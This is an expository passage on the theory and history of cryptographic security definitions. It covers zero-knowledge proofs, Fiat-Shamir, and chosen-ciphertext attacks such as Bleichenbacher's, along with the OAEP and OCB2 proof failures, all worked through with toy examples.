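An *interactive proof* has two parties. The prover, who may have unlimited computing power, makes a claim. The verifier, who has only polynomial time, tosses coins, questions the prover and finally accepts or rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues required two properties:

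- *Completeness*: if the claim is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover, however powerful and whatever it sends, can make the verifier accept with more than negligible probability.

One of their examples is the claim that a number y is a square modulo N. As in Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, nobody has published an efficient way to check this without the factors of N. The prover knows a square root x of y and wants to keep it secret. In one round of the protocol:

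1. The prover picks a random r and sends u = r² mod N.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1, as a challenge.
3. If the challenge is 0, the prover sends w = r. If it is 1, the prover sends w = rx mod N.
4. The verifier checks that w² equals u (for 0) or uy (for 1), modulo N.

Suppose N = 77 and the claim is that 23 is a square modulo 77. The prover knows that x = 10 is a root, because 100 leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77. If r is 13, then u is 15, because 169 leaves remainder 15.

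| Challenge | Answer w | w² mod 77 | The verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13² gives 15 | u = 15 |
| 1 | 13 × 10, which gives 53 | 53² gives 37 | uy = 15 × 23, which gives 37 |

The verifier learns nothing about the secret from either answer alone. The number 13 is random and unrelated to the secret, and 53 is the secret multiplied by a random number that the verifier does not see.

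If the claim is false, u and uy cannot both be squares, because dividing one by the other would make y a square too. So whatever u a cheating prover sends, at least one of the two challenges has no correct answer, and the prover must send u before learning the challenge. A cheater can prepare for one of them. For example, 6 is not a square modulo 77. A cheater who expects challenge 1 can pick w = 2 and send u = 52, because 52 × 6 leaves remainder 4, which is 2². But if the challenge is 0, the cheater needs a square root of 52 modulo 77, and there is none.

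The cheater therefore passes one round with probability at most one half, and twenty rounds with probability at most about one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues ran as many rounds as N has binary digits. The verifier does not have to trust the prover, but its own coin tosses must be random, because a cheater who could predict them would pass every round.

### What "reveals nothing" means

The verifier's *view* is everything it sees in the conversation, including its own coin tosses. A protocol is *zero-knowledge* if, for every efficient verifier V*, there is an efficient simulator S whose output, for every true claim, is indistinguishable from V*'s view of a conversation with the real prover.

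S receives the claim but has neither the secret nor any contact with the prover. If S exists, then anything V* can compute after the conversation, it could also have computed without the conversation, by running S. Semantic security has the same form, with a ciphertext in place of the conversation. V* can be any efficient program, including one that ignores the protocol and sends whatever messages might make the prover leak information. The definition covers only true claims because an honest prover makes no others.

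To simulate a round of the square protocol, S guesses the challenge before choosing u. It picks a random w and sets u = w² if the guess is 0, or u = w²/y if the guess is 1. Then it runs V* on u. If V* sends the challenge that S guessed, w is the right answer and S records the round. If not, S resets V* to its state before the round and tries again, which cryptographers call *rewinding*. In the toy example, a guess of 1 with w = 53 gives u = 15, because 15 × 23 and 53² both leave remainder 37 when divided by 77. The real prover used the secret 10 to produce this same round, which S produced without using the secret.

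Since y is a square, u is a uniformly random square whichever challenge S guessed, so V*'s challenge cannot depend on the guess. Whatever rule V* uses to choose its challenge, such as choosing 1 whenever u is odd, the guess is right half the time. S therefore needs two tries per round on average, and the rounds it records have exactly the same probabilities as real ones.

Because anyone can produce such conversations without knowing a square root, a recording proves nothing to a third party, who cannot tell whether the prover took part or the verifier made it up. The verifier in a live conversation is convinced because it received u before it tossed the coin. S can produce its conversations only because it controls V* and can erase V*'s memory of failed attempts. A cheating prover cannot do that to a real verifier, which rejects at the first wrong answer. For twenty rounds S needs about forty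 tries, while the cheater has to guess all twenty challenges correctly the first time.

### Verifiers that break the rules

A simple protocol for proving that a number y is not a square shows why the definition has to cover every verifier. The verifier picks a random r, tosses a coin, and sends either r² or yr². The prover says which it was. If y is not a square, then r² is a square and yr² is not, so a prover who can recognize squares always answers correctly. If y is a square, both are random squares, and the prover can only guess.

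A verifier who follows these rules learns nothing, because it already knows the answer. But a dishonest verifier could send 42 and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square modulo N, which it may have been unable to compute itself. Goldwasser and colleagues prevented this by making the verifier first convince the prover that it built its number according to the rules, without revealing the result of its coin flip.

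They also explained why the view has to include the verifier's coin tosses. Suppose a prover tries to show that N is composite by returning a random square root of any square the verifier sends. Anyone could fake the messages, a square and one of its roots, by choosing the root first. But a verifier who used its coin tosses to choose x and then sent x² knows both x and the returned root, and at least half the time the two let it factor N, as in Rabin's proof.

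A verifier may start with information of its own, perhaps from an earlier conversation, and the 1989 definition gives the simulator the same information. This addition let Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a zero-knowledge protocol remains zero-knowledge when the parties repeat it one run after another, which they could not prove without it. Zero-knowledge is harder to preserve when many proofs run at the same time.

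### Three colours and locked boxes

The square protocol handles one kind of claim. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, published in full in 1991, covered every claim in NP, the class of claims that have short proofs an efficient algorithm can check. They needed a protocol for only one problem, whether the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm can translate any NP claim into a graph that has such a colouring exactly when the claim is true.

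The prover knows a colouring. In each round she shuffles the three colours at random, so all the red points might become blue, and locks the new colour of each point in its own box. The verifier picks a line at random, and the prover hands over the keys to the boxes at its two ends. The verifier checks that the colours inside differ. It sees only two different colours chosen at random, and because the prover reshuffles the colours each round, the verifier cannot combine rounds to work out the colouring.

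If the graph has no proper colouring, at least one line must join two points of the same colour, or a box must contain something that is not a colour. With m lines, the verifier therefore catches a cheater with probability at least 1/m in each round. Goldreich and colleagues ran m² rounds, so a cheater escapes detection with probability at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²). For a graph with 10 lines, there are 100 rounds and the probability is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

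To run the protocol without physical boxes, the prover uses *commitments*, which hide a value until she opens them and prevent her from changing it in the meantime. She can encrypt each colour with fresh random bits, so that the verifier can't identify it by encrypting every possible colour and comparing the results. To open a box, she reveals the colour and the bits, and the verifier redoes the encryption to check that it matches. Each ciphertext must have only one possible decryption, or a cheating prover could choose a box's colour after hearing which line the verifier picked. Commitments exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

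The simulator picks a line in advance, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, and fills all the other boxes with zeros. If V* picks that line, the simulator opens the two boxes. Otherwise it rewinds V* and starts the round again, so each round takes about m tries on average. V*'s choice may depend on the ciphertexts, but if V* chose noticeably differently for the simulator's boxes than for a real colouring, it could be used to distinguish encryptions of different values. The proof uses the hybrid argument from Goldwasser and Micali's work to turn such a V* into an adversary against the encryption.

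Goldreich and colleagues saw this as a general tool for designing protocols. The designer first writes a protocol that is secure if everyone follows the rules, then has each party prove in zero knowledge that every message it sends follows them. A poker player could then prove that she had played correctly without revealing her factors.

### Three strengths of zero-knowledge

The simulations of the square protocol and the colouring protocol differ in quality. A protocol is *perfect* zero-knowledge if the simulator's output has exactly the same probabilities as the real view, as it does for the square protocol. In *statistical* zero-knowledge, the two may differ by a negligible amount, so even an adversary with unlimited time could hardly ever tell them apart if given a reasonable number of samples. For example, if the simulator for the square protocol gave up after m failed tries in any of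 its m rounds, its output would differ slightly from the real view. It would fail with probability at most m/2ᵐ, or about 0.00002 for twenty rounds.

*Computational* zero-knowledge requires only that no efficient adversary can tell the difference. The colouring protocol achieves no more than this, because someone with unlimited time could open all the boxes and find the zeros. This matters in practice because an eavesdropper can record the conversation, break the encryption years later and read the colouring.

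Statistical zero-knowledge proofs, which protect the secret even from unlimited computing power, probably do not exist for every NP claim. Results by Fortnow and by Boppana, Håstad and Zachos imply that if an NP-complete problem had such a proof, a hierarchy of complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct would collapse. Gilles Brassard and colleagues avoided this obstacle by weakening soundness. Their protocols, which cryptographers call *arguments*, keep the secret safe from unlimited computing power, but a prover who can factor large numbers during the conversation may be able to cheat.

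### Proving that one knows something

If a bank publishes a square y for each customer, everybody accepts that y has a root, but the bank wants to know whether the person on the line knows it. That person needs to give a *proof of knowledge*. Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested the idea, but defining it precisely took years. Goldreich and colleagues avoided relying on the notion in their 1991 paper because they thought the existing definitions inadequate, and Bellare and Goldreich wrote in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992) that the commonly cited definitions kept misleading new researchers.

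The definitions use an *extractor*, an efficient algorithm that can run the prover and rewind it. A prover counts as knowing the secret if the extractor can recover the secret from it whenever the prover convinces the verifier more often than a cheater could by luck. In the square protocol, the extractor lets the prover send u = 15, sends challenge 0 and receives 13. It then rewinds the prover to just after it sent u, sends challenge 1 and receives 53. Dividing 53 by 13 modulo 77 gives the secret root, 10. A prover who passes a round more than half the time must be able to answer both challenges for some u, so this method works on any such prover.

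A real verifier cannot rewind the prover to get both answers. But if a prover uses the same r in two rounds and the challenges differ, the verifier can do the same division and recover the secret.

Simulators and extractors of this kind both depend on returning a machine to an earlier state. Goldwasser pointed out that this fails for quantum machines because a quantum state cannot be copied, so cryptographers have had to look for other proofs for those machines.

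### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who takes part, and both parties have to be present. In *How to Prove Yourself*, Fiat and Shamir (1986) found a way to prove a statement without the verifier taking part. They started from an identification protocol in which the prover shows that she knows a square root modulo a number that is hard to factor. They reported that this protocol typically took 1 to 4 per cent as many modular multiplications as RSA, which suited it to the weak processors in smart cards.

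Their transformation uses a hash function, a public function that turns a string of any length into a short string that looks random. The prover prepares the opening messages u for all the rounds at once, hashes them, and uses the bits of the hash as the challenges. She then publishes the opening messages and her answers, and anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers. If she hashes a document along with the opening messages, the proof is a digital signature on the document, because changing the document would change the challenges.

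The hash function replaces the coin toss. A cheater cannot choose u to fit the challenge, because every change to u produces a new and unpredictable challenge. But she can keep trying in private until the challenges happen to match the ones she prepared for. Twenty rounds are enough against a live verifier, but here she would succeed after about a million attempts, which a computer can make very quickly. With 128 rounds, she would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

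After the transformation, anyone can check the published proof, so the recipient can use it to convince others, which a recording of the live conversation could not do. Goldreich and colleagues noted that a single-message zero-knowledge proof is possible only for claims that an efficient randomized algorithm could check unaided. The security proofs for the transformation therefore rely on an idealization, the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as a box that returns a fresh random string for each new input. Nobody can learn an output except by querying the box. A simulator that controls the box can choose the challenge first and make the box return it later.

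In the protocol for squares, two answers to the same opening message reveal the secret. Groth (2001), in *Extracting Witnesses from Proofs of Knowledge in the Random Oracle Model*, proved that in this model the transformation turns three-message protocols with this property into something that is almost a proof of knowledge. Real hash functions are published programs, so an adversary can study their code as well as ask for their outputs. A proof in the random oracle model therefore does not show that a scheme is secure with the hash function its users choose.

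## Stronger attackers, broken standards and disputed proofs, 1988–2019

The eavesdropper in Goldwasser and Micali's definition can read ciphertexts and encrypt messages of its own, but it cannot get anyone to use the secret key. Real attackers often can, for example when a notary signs whatever documents clients bring in, or when a web server tries to decrypt whatever a browser sends. Cryptographers gradually rewrote their security games to give the adversary this kind of access, first for signatures and then for encryption.

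### Forging one signature after seeing many

In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can check it with the public key. Diffie and Hellman had suggested signing a message by applying the decryption function to it. With RSA, the signature on M is Mᵈ mod N, and the verifier checks that its e-th power mod N is M. In the toy system with N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the signature on 2 is 29, and the verifier accepts it because 29³ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 33.

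This scheme is easy to forge. Anyone can pick a number such as 6 and cube it modulo 33 to get 18, which makes 6 a valid signature on 18, though the forger does not get to choose the message. Multiplying two signatures also gives a valid signature on the product of their messages. Someone who gets the signer to sign 2 and 7 receives 29 and 28, and can multiply these modulo 33 to get 20, a valid signature on 14.

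Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that designers called their schemes "secure" without saying what kind of attack they were secure against. John Pollard broke one scheme in their survey: he could forge a signature on any message using only the public key. He then broke a second version, and five other people broke a third.

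Their definition combines the strongest attack with the easiest way to win. In an *adaptive chosen-message attack*, the forger can get the signer's signature on any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins by producing an *existential forgery*, a valid signature on any message the signer did not sign, even a meaningless one. A scheme is *unforgeable* if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. A forged signature on gibberish may do no harm, but it counts as a win so that the definition doesn't need to list which messages matter.

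Many cryptographers thought that no scheme could meet this definition and also have a proof based on factoring. Such a proof would give a method for factoring the signer's modulus with the help of any forger. An attacker could then use the same method, but have the real signer sign the messages instead of a forger, and factor the modulus. Rabin's signatures, which are square roots, fail this way. A 1980 paper made this argument, and the 1988 paper adds that Rivest himself had misled the earlier paper's writer.

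Goldwasser and colleagues avoided the paradox by putting a random number r in the public key. Their reduction chooses r and needs a forger that succeeds for a good share of all possible values. A real signer signs only for the one r in its own key, so an attacker cannot use the signer in place of the forger.

Unforgeability guarantees integrity but not secrecy. A signature can be unforgeable even if it contains the entire message in plain text. Unforgeability also does not stop someone from presenting a genuine signature twice, so a signed payment order needs a date or a serial number.

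### Letting the adversary decrypt

In the stronger games for encryption, the adversary plays the indistinguishability game but can also have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted. In Moni Naor and Moti Yung's 1990 version, it loses this ability before it receives the target, the ciphertext it has to identify. Cryptographers call this non-adaptive version a *lunchtime attack*, after the idea of an intruder using someone's computer while the owner is out. In Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon's 1991 version, the adversary keeps the ability after receiving the target and may submit any ciphertext except the target itself. A scheme is secure against *adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack* if every efficient adversary has only a negligible advantage in this second game.

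Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is not secure against an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. The adversary multiplies the target ciphertext by the public number y, which flips the encrypted bit, and submits the result to the decryption box. The box decrypts it because it differs from the target, and the adversary flips the answer back. A lunchtime adversary cannot do this because it loses access to the box before it receives the target.

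In 1991 Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor proposed a definition of security against such alterations. A scheme is *non-malleable* if an adversary who sees a ciphertext cannot produce a different one whose message is meaningfully related to the original message. Suppose bidders in an auction encrypt their bids with the toy RSA system. A rival who intercepts 31, the encryption of a bid of 4, can multiply it by 8, the encryption of 2, and get 17, the encryption of 8, doubling the bid without learning it. Against an adversary that keeps its decryption box, non-malleability is equivalent to indistinguishability.

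Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* describes the first schemes with proofs against adaptive attack as quite impractical. People often regarded weakness to chosen-ciphertext attack as theoretical, because few attackers seemed likely to have access to a machine that would decrypt anything they sent it.

### A million questions to a web server

In the 1990s, browsers and web servers set up secure connections with SSL, the predecessor of today's TLS. The browser encrypted a random secret with the server's RSA key, and both sides derived their session keys from it. Before encrypting the secret, the browser placed it in a block formatted according to PKCS #1, a standard from the company RSA. The block began with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, another 0 and the secret. If the decrypted block did not fit this format, the server sent an alert and closed the connection.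 Otherwise it carried on, so anyone could send the server a ciphertext and learn whether its decryption had the right format.

Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker could decrypt a message by learning only whether a server accepted each ciphertext it was sent. The attacker records c, the encryption of someone else's block m, multiplies it by sᵉ for a chosen s, and sends the server the result, which is an encryption of ms mod N. If the server accepts it, ms mod N must begin with the bytes 0 and 2, which confines m to narrow ranges. The attacker uses these ranges to choose the next s, and repeats until only one value of m is left.

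Most of the queries come in the early steps. By Bleichenbacher's cautious estimate for a 1,024-bit key, a random number has the right format about once in 364,000 tries, and he allowed for three such searches. After that, the attacker can choose multipliers that are much more likely to work. Each halving of the remaining range then takes about 11 queries, so the thousand or so halvings add only about 11,000. The total is roughly 2²⁰, or a little over a million. In his tests against a server he simulated, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. Hal Finney checked three real SSL servers for him, and two of them leaked the information the attack needs. The attack exposes the session the attacker recorded, but not the server's private key.

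In a notice reposted as *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), RSA told customers that SSL servers were among the products potentially at risk but that S/MIME secure e-mail was not. RSA then revised the standard, and users who wanted to keep the old format received patches, according to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*. By 2001, Shoup could describe security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack as the generally accepted requirement for general-purpose encryption.

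Rackoff and Simon's definition covers Bleichenbacher's attack because the adversary in their game has more access than he needed. An adversary who can obtain full decryptions can also check their format. A scheme that meets the definition therefore resists attackers who learn only whether the format is right, even if nobody foresaw that servers would send alerts revealing this.

### The gap in the proof of OAEP

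The revised standard used OAEP, a padding method that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published in 1994 with what most people took to be a proof of chosen-ciphertext security. To encrypt a message x, the sender appends a string of zeros, picks a random r and computes

s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by zeros), t = H(s) ⊕ r,

where G and H are hash functions and ⊕ is XOR. The ciphertext is f(s, t), where f is RSA or another function that only the receiver can invert. The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

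The proof treats G and H as random oracles. An adversary that has not queried G at r cannot control whether the zeros appear, so the receiver will almost certainly reject its ciphertext. The reduction can therefore answer decryption requests without the secret key, by searching the adversary's oracle queries for the r and s that produce each ciphertext.

Shoup noticed that this reasoning stops working once the adversary has the target, so the original argument covered only lunchtime attacks. The sender, not the adversary, queried G at the target's r*, and the adversary may be able to build another valid ciphertext with the same r*. His counterexample is a function f that leaves s readable and scrambles only t, in a way that lets anyone turn a scrambled t into a scrambled t ⊕ δ for any chosen δ. This f is still hard to invert, because t stays hidden. But the adversary can flip some message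 bits in s, adjust t so that r* stays the same, and have the result decrypted. Shoup could not prove that such functions exist, but he showed that no proof treating f as a black box could establish the security of OAEP in general.

RSA-OAEP, the version in the standard, could still be proved secure. In *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues proved that OAEP is secure in the random oracle model if nobody can recover even s from f(s, t), a condition that rules out Shoup's counterexample. For RSA, recovering s alone is as hard as recovering both s and t. Shoup, who had already found a proof for RSA with exponent 3, remarked that RSA-OAEP was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design".

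The repaired theorem gives a weak guarantee at practical key lengths. The reduction may have to evaluate f once for every pair of queries to G and H, so it turns an adversary that makes 2⁵⁰ queries to each into an algorithm that inverts RSA in about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Factoring a 1,024-bit modulus already inverts RSA in an estimated 2⁸⁰ steps, so the theorem does not rule out such an adversary at that key length. Cryptographers call a reduction *tight* if the algorithm it produces is nearly as efficient as the adversary.

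### Proofs with an ideal hash function

A tighter reduction would still rely on the random oracle. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi built schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function (*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, 2002; main result from 1998).

The idea is to add a trap to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer reads it as a program, runs that program with the message as input, and compares the output with the oracle's answer for the message. If they match, the signer reveals the secret key. With a true random oracle, an adversary can find a program that produces a match only by luck. With a real hash function, the adversary submits the function's own program, and the outputs always match. The full construction also has to keep the signer efficient when the program runs for a long time.

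Nobody would design such a scheme for use, and Canetti and his two colleagues called their examples "unnatural" and did not claim that any published scheme had this flaw. But their result refuted a common belief that a proof in the model rules out attacks that work with every hash function. The three could not agree on a conclusion for the paper, so each wrote his own. Shoup, who was not one of the three, thought that designing for the model was good engineering, at least while the alternatives were too slow.

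### The quarrel over the word "proof"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians known for their work on elliptic-curve cryptography, turned such cases into a general criticism in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, circulated in 2004. They thought the word "proof" led users to expect too much. The theorems depend on unproven assumptions and idealized models, a loose reduction may guarantee nothing at the key lengths in use, and the history of OAEP suggested that specialists did not check one another's proofs carefully. They preferred to call the results "reductionist" arguments.

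Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 with an essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He said that it felt ridiculous to have to answer, and set out what he considered the fallacies in their case. Others joined both sides over the next few years.

Koblitz and Menezes were right that a user can infer little from the bare statement that a scheme has a proof. Their point about loose reductions is a reason to state theorems with exact figures, as Fujisaki and colleagues did, so that anyone can work out which key lengths a theorem covers. The OAEP episode supports both sides of the dispute over proofs. Its flawed proof went unchallenged for about six years, but Shoup found the gap by comparing each step with the definition. The padding that Bleichenbacher attacked had no proof to check.

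### A proved standard that failed completely

The most damaging case was OCB2, a method of *authenticated encryption* that Rogaway published with a security proof in 2004. Authenticated encryption gives two people who share a secret key both secrecy and integrity, so the receiver rejects any ciphertext that the sender did not produce. ISO, the international standards body, adopted OCB2 in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker could forge a ciphertext after seeing a single encrypted message.

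OCB2 uses a block cipher E, which scrambles one fixed-length block at a time, and hides the cipher's inputs with secret masks. For a two-block message the masks are 2L, 4L and 12L, and for a one-block message they are 2L and 6L, with the last in each case used for the tag. All are multiples of a secret value L in an arithmetic where 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Suppose the attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message whose first block is ℓ, the block that OCB2 uses to encode the length of a full block, and whose second block m is known. The ciphertext blocks are

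C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ) and C₂ = m ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ).

The attacker now sends the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with m ⊕ C₂ as its authentication tag. OCB2 treats the last block of a message differently from the others, and this message has only one block, so the receiver computes E(2L ⊕ ℓ) and XORs it with the block to get the message 2L ⊕ ℓ. The correct tag for that message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ ℓ) = E(4L ⊕ ℓ) = m ⊕ C₂, so the receiver accepts the forgery every time.

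Rogaway's proof had two steps. The first was that the masked cipher was indistinguishable from an ideal one as long as the adversary followed certain rules, roughly that it never used the same mask in both of the ways OCB2 uses masks. The second was that OCB2 was secure when built from the ideal cipher. Both steps could be true without OCB2 itself being secure, because a forger can make the receiver break the rules, as this attack does with the mask 2L. Inoue and Minematsu reported that OCB1 and OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2, do not have the flaw.

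They had been rereading the proof for educational purposes, and at first tried to fix what looked like a small flaw. Their forgeries did not break secrecy, but within about three weeks Bertram Poettering had found a first attack on it, and *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) had shown how to recover messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), which merged the accounts of the attacks, reported that ISO was removing the method from its standards. In a short online post written when the first attack appeared, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", but noted that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years.

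### Wrong model, wrong proof, wrong implementation

| Failure | Kind | Could a definition have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| RSA padding in SSL | Wrong model: designers considered only eavesdroppers | Yes, one that lets the adversary request decryptions |
| Schemes with no secure hash function | Wrong model: real hash functions are public programs | Yes, one that gives the adversary the program |
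| OAEP in general, OCB2 | Wrong proof | No |
| Receivers that leak why they rejected a ciphertext | Wrong implementation | Only if the game includes everything the receiver reveals |

A security definition has to list what the adversary sees and does, so cryptographers can correct a wrong model by adding whatever the list left out. A definition cannot prevent mistakes in a proof, but the one for integrity settled at once whether OCB2 was broken, because it counts any accepted forgery as a win for the adversary. In the argument over mental poker, nobody had been able to say what would count as a break.

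Implementations can fail even when the model and the proof are sound. The receiver in the chosen-ciphertext game gives the same answer, "reject", to every invalid ciphertext. In 2001 James Manger pointed out that RSA-OAEP software was likely to reveal, through different error messages or response times, whether the decrypted number was too large or the later check had failed. An attacker who could tell these apart needed only about a thousand queries, compared with Bleichenbacher's million. Servers using the old padding also had to make every rejection look the same and take the same time, and researchers kept finding ones that did not, until TLS 1.3 dropped this use of RSA in 2018.

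## When independent definitions agree, and when they come apart

A successful attack can show that a definition of security left something out, but by then the scheme may be in use. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, offered a way to judge a definition without waiting for an attack. They proved that three very different definitions of secure encryption were equivalent, and took this as "evidence that the right formalization of the notion of security has been reached". The three were semantic security, indistinguishability and a definition Andrew Yao had published in 1982.

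Sloan explained in his thesis why this mattered. Cryptographers had proved several protocols secure using indistinguishability, but nobody knew whether those protocols were secure in general or only under that definition. If all reasonable definitions were equivalent, nobody would have to choose between them.

### Secrecy measured by the length of a hint

Yao's definition comes from information theory. Alice has a long series of messages, drawn from a distribution that she and Bob both know, and wants to send Bob just enough bits for him to work out all of them. If each message is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, she needs one bit per message. Now suppose Alice and Bob also have an encryption of each message, but not the secret key. A scheme is secure if, for every distribution, having the ciphertexts reduces the average number of bits per message by no more than a negligible amount.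 Alice and Bob must use efficient algorithms, since with unlimited time Bob could work out the messages from the ciphertexts alone.

To prove that this definition implies indistinguishability, Rackoff showed that any adversary that can tell "yes" from "no" lets Alice save a bit. Suppose her messages, written as bits, are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. She tells Bob only whether each bit differs from the next one, so she sends the four bits 1, 0, 1, 0. Bob now knows that the messages are either 10011 or 01100. He runs the adversary on the five ciphertexts. If its guesses are 11010, they match the first candidate in three places and the second in two, so he picks the first.

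With five messages and a weak adversary, Bob would often choose wrongly. With 100,000 messages and an adversary that is right 51 per cent of the time, his chance of choosing wrongly is at most about two in a billion. Alice has saved only one bit in 100,000, but that saving is not negligible in the technical sense, because the number of messages needed is polynomial in the key length.

The proof in the other direction starts with a method by which Alice and Bob use the ciphertexts to shorten the hint. It then uses the hybrid argument again, replacing the ciphertexts one at a time with encryptions of an unrelated random message. Once all of them have been replaced, Alice and Bob could have made the ciphertexts themselves, so the method can no longer both shorten the hint and work. At least one replacement must therefore make the hint noticeably longer or make Bob fail noticeably more often.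 An adversary can put a ciphertext in that position, run the method, and use the hint's length and whether Bob fails to guess, better than chance, whether the ciphertext contains the original message or the random one. Micali and colleagues proved that Yao's definition and semantic security are each equivalent to indistinguishability, without comparing the two directly.

### Adjusting the definitions until they agreed

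The three definitions were not equivalent as first published. Sloan's scheme, which leaves two messages unencrypted, exposed the flaw in the 1984 wording of semantic security. It also meets Yao's definition, because those messages are so rare that recognizing them saves Alice almost no bits. Sloan's rule that the key generator must not know the message distribution removed both discrepancies.

Sloan also changed Yao's definition by making Alice and Bob circuits instead of ordinary programs. Two programs might compress messages better just because they share a random string, and a ciphertext can serve as that string even if it reveals nothing about its message. Circuits can already have a random string built in.

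Even then, the theorem leaves two notions of security. The message can depend on the key if the receiver publishes the key in a directory, but not if the receiver generates the key only after the sender has chosen the message. The three definitions are equivalent within each setting, but the definitions for one setting are not equivalent to those for the other.

Sloan said he preferred his version partly because it made the definitions equivalent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if he had not been aiming for it. But he also had a practical reason, since designers normally want a scheme to protect messages whatever distribution they are drawn from. If the agreement had depended on careful tuning, later changes to the definitions would probably have broken it. According to *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998),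 Oded Goldreich refined semantic security and also reworked the definitions for adversaries that are ordinary programs, and the equivalences still held.

Two definitions can also be equivalent even if converting between them weakens the guarantee. According to Dodis and Ruhl, the original conversion could turn an advantage of one in a thousand into one in a million, whereas theirs only halves it. A negligible advantage stays negligible under either conversion, but for a key of fixed length the difference may determine whether a theorem guarantees anything.

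A more serious weakness is that all three definitions assume the same adversary. Sloan stated at the outset that his adversary could only listen, not alter messages or inject new ones. Agreement among the three therefore could not provide evidence of security when a server reveals whether a ciphertext has the right format.

### The precedent from 1936

Logicians used the same kind of evidence fifty years earlier to define exactly which functions a person can compute by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions and substituting them into one another. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations for deriving a function's values. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the two approaches give the same functions, and in 1936 Church cited this as a reason to think that they had captured the idea of computing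 by fixed rules. That year Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and showed that such machines compute exactly the functions that can be defined in the lambda calculus. Every general model of computation that people have since accepted as realistic computes the same functions.

This is stronger evidence than Micali and colleagues had, because the definitions were more different to begin with and the agreement has lasted for ninety years. Yet Gödel was persuaded by Turing's analysis of a person calculating on paper, not by the agreement between Church's definition and his own. Turing compared his definition with what it was supposed to describe, by arguing that his machine could imitate every step such a person could take.

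The agreement also concerns only what can be computed eventually. Factoring a thousand-digit number is computable in this sense, and so is breaking any public-key scheme. Cryptographers needed a different notion, efficient computation, and they could not have learned this from the 1936 agreement.

### Where tampering and reading coincide

By the 1990s, cryptographers had two security goals for encryption, indistinguishability and non-malleability. They also had three kinds of attack, in which the adversary has no access to a decryption box, has access only until the target ciphertext arrives, or keeps access afterward. Combining each goal with each attack gives six definitions, and Bellare and colleagues worked out how they are related.

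| Attack | Does non-malleability imply indistinguishability? | Does indistinguishability imply non-malleability? |
|---|---|---|
| No decryption box | Yes | No |
| Box until the target arrives | Yes | No |
| Box before and after | Yes | Yes |

Under the weaker attacks, the goals differ because a scheme can hide messages without preventing tampering. One example starts with a secure scheme and sends two ciphertexts, the first of the message and the second of the message with every bit flipped. The receiver decrypts only the first. An eavesdropper learns nothing from either, but anyone who swaps them has a valid encryption of the flipped message, so 0110 becomes 1001.

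If the adversary keeps its decryption box, the swap also reveals the message, as flipping an encrypted bit did in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. The general proof works the same way. An adversary that can turn the target into an encryption of a related message can have the new ciphertext decrypted and check which of the two candidate messages the result is related to.

Whether the two definitions agree therefore depends on the attack. Indistinguishability against an adversary that keeps its decryption box implies the other five definitions, and Bellare and colleagues took this as support for making it the standard meaning of chosen-ciphertext security. They also noted in 1998 that nobody seemed to have defined semantic security for chosen-ciphertext attacks, though they expected it to be equivalent to indistinguishability there too.

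Dividing the attacks more finely produces more separations between definitions. Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, classified attacks by how many decryptions the adversary can request before and after receiving the target ciphertext. They found that no number of later requests can make up for one missing earlier request, or the other way round.

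### Symbols and bits

Another group of researchers had been analysing protocols without probabilities or running times. They treated an encrypted message as a symbolic expression, such as {M}K for the message M under the key K, with the rule that only someone who has K can recover M. This makes reasoning simple enough to automate, but the approach takes the security of encryption as given.

Abadi and Rogaway (2000), in *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography*, connected this approach to indistinguishability. They replace each part of an expression that the adversary cannot decrypt with a blank box, and call two expressions equivalent if the resulting patterns match. So {0}K and {1}K are equivalent, because each becomes a box, but (K, {0}K) and (K, {1}K) are not, because the adversary can use K to decrypt. They proved that if two expressions are equivalent, the corresponding bit strings are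 indistinguishable, provided the encryption scheme meets a suitable definition of security.

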